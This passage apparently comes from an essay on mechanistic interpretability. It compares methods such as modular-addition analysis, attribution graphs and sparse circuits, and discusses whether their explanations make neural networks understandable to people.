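| Algorithm for modular addition | The original network, on all inputs | Yes | Yes | Nearly complete, apart from the middle step | A reader who knows some trigonometry |
| Proofs for the largest of four numbers | The original network, on all inputs | Yes | Yes | Of the main method, but not of the noise | Specialists |
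| Attribution graphs | A substitute, on one prompt | Of the substitute | Partly, with experiments on the original | Of some steps | Specialists with software |
| Sparse circuits | The sparse model itself, for one behaviour | Yes | Yes, for that behaviour | Of the simplest behaviours | Specialists, at about a day per circuit |
| Explanations of single weights | The sparse model's parts | Yes | Partly | Of parts, not of the whole | Specialists |

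The modular-addition network comes close to being interpretable in the 2017 sense, and it probably is interpretable under the 2018 wording, which allows for expertise and tools. The researchers achieved this without changing any of its parameters. They did a great deal of manual work to produce an account of the network that a person can now read in about an hour.

Researchers judge whether they understand a network mostly by their own success in predicting and altering what it does. Ameisen and colleagues also had language models rate their features, but say they still rely heavily on subjective evaluation. An experiment like the one with apartment prices could show whether other people learn as much from the researchers' explanations. Researchers might give participants the algorithm for modular addition, or the circuit for closing lists, and ask them which inputs will cause mistakes.

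Doran and colleagues' remark about most users is still true of language models in everyday use, but it now seems too mild, because even the specialists who build the models can't follow the whole mapping from inputs to outputs. If a bank used such a model to decide on loans, it could hire these specialists to trace a few refusals, and its credit analyst would then know something about those refusals. But she would still have to run the model again to find out how an extra $15,000 in income would affect the decision on the next applicant.
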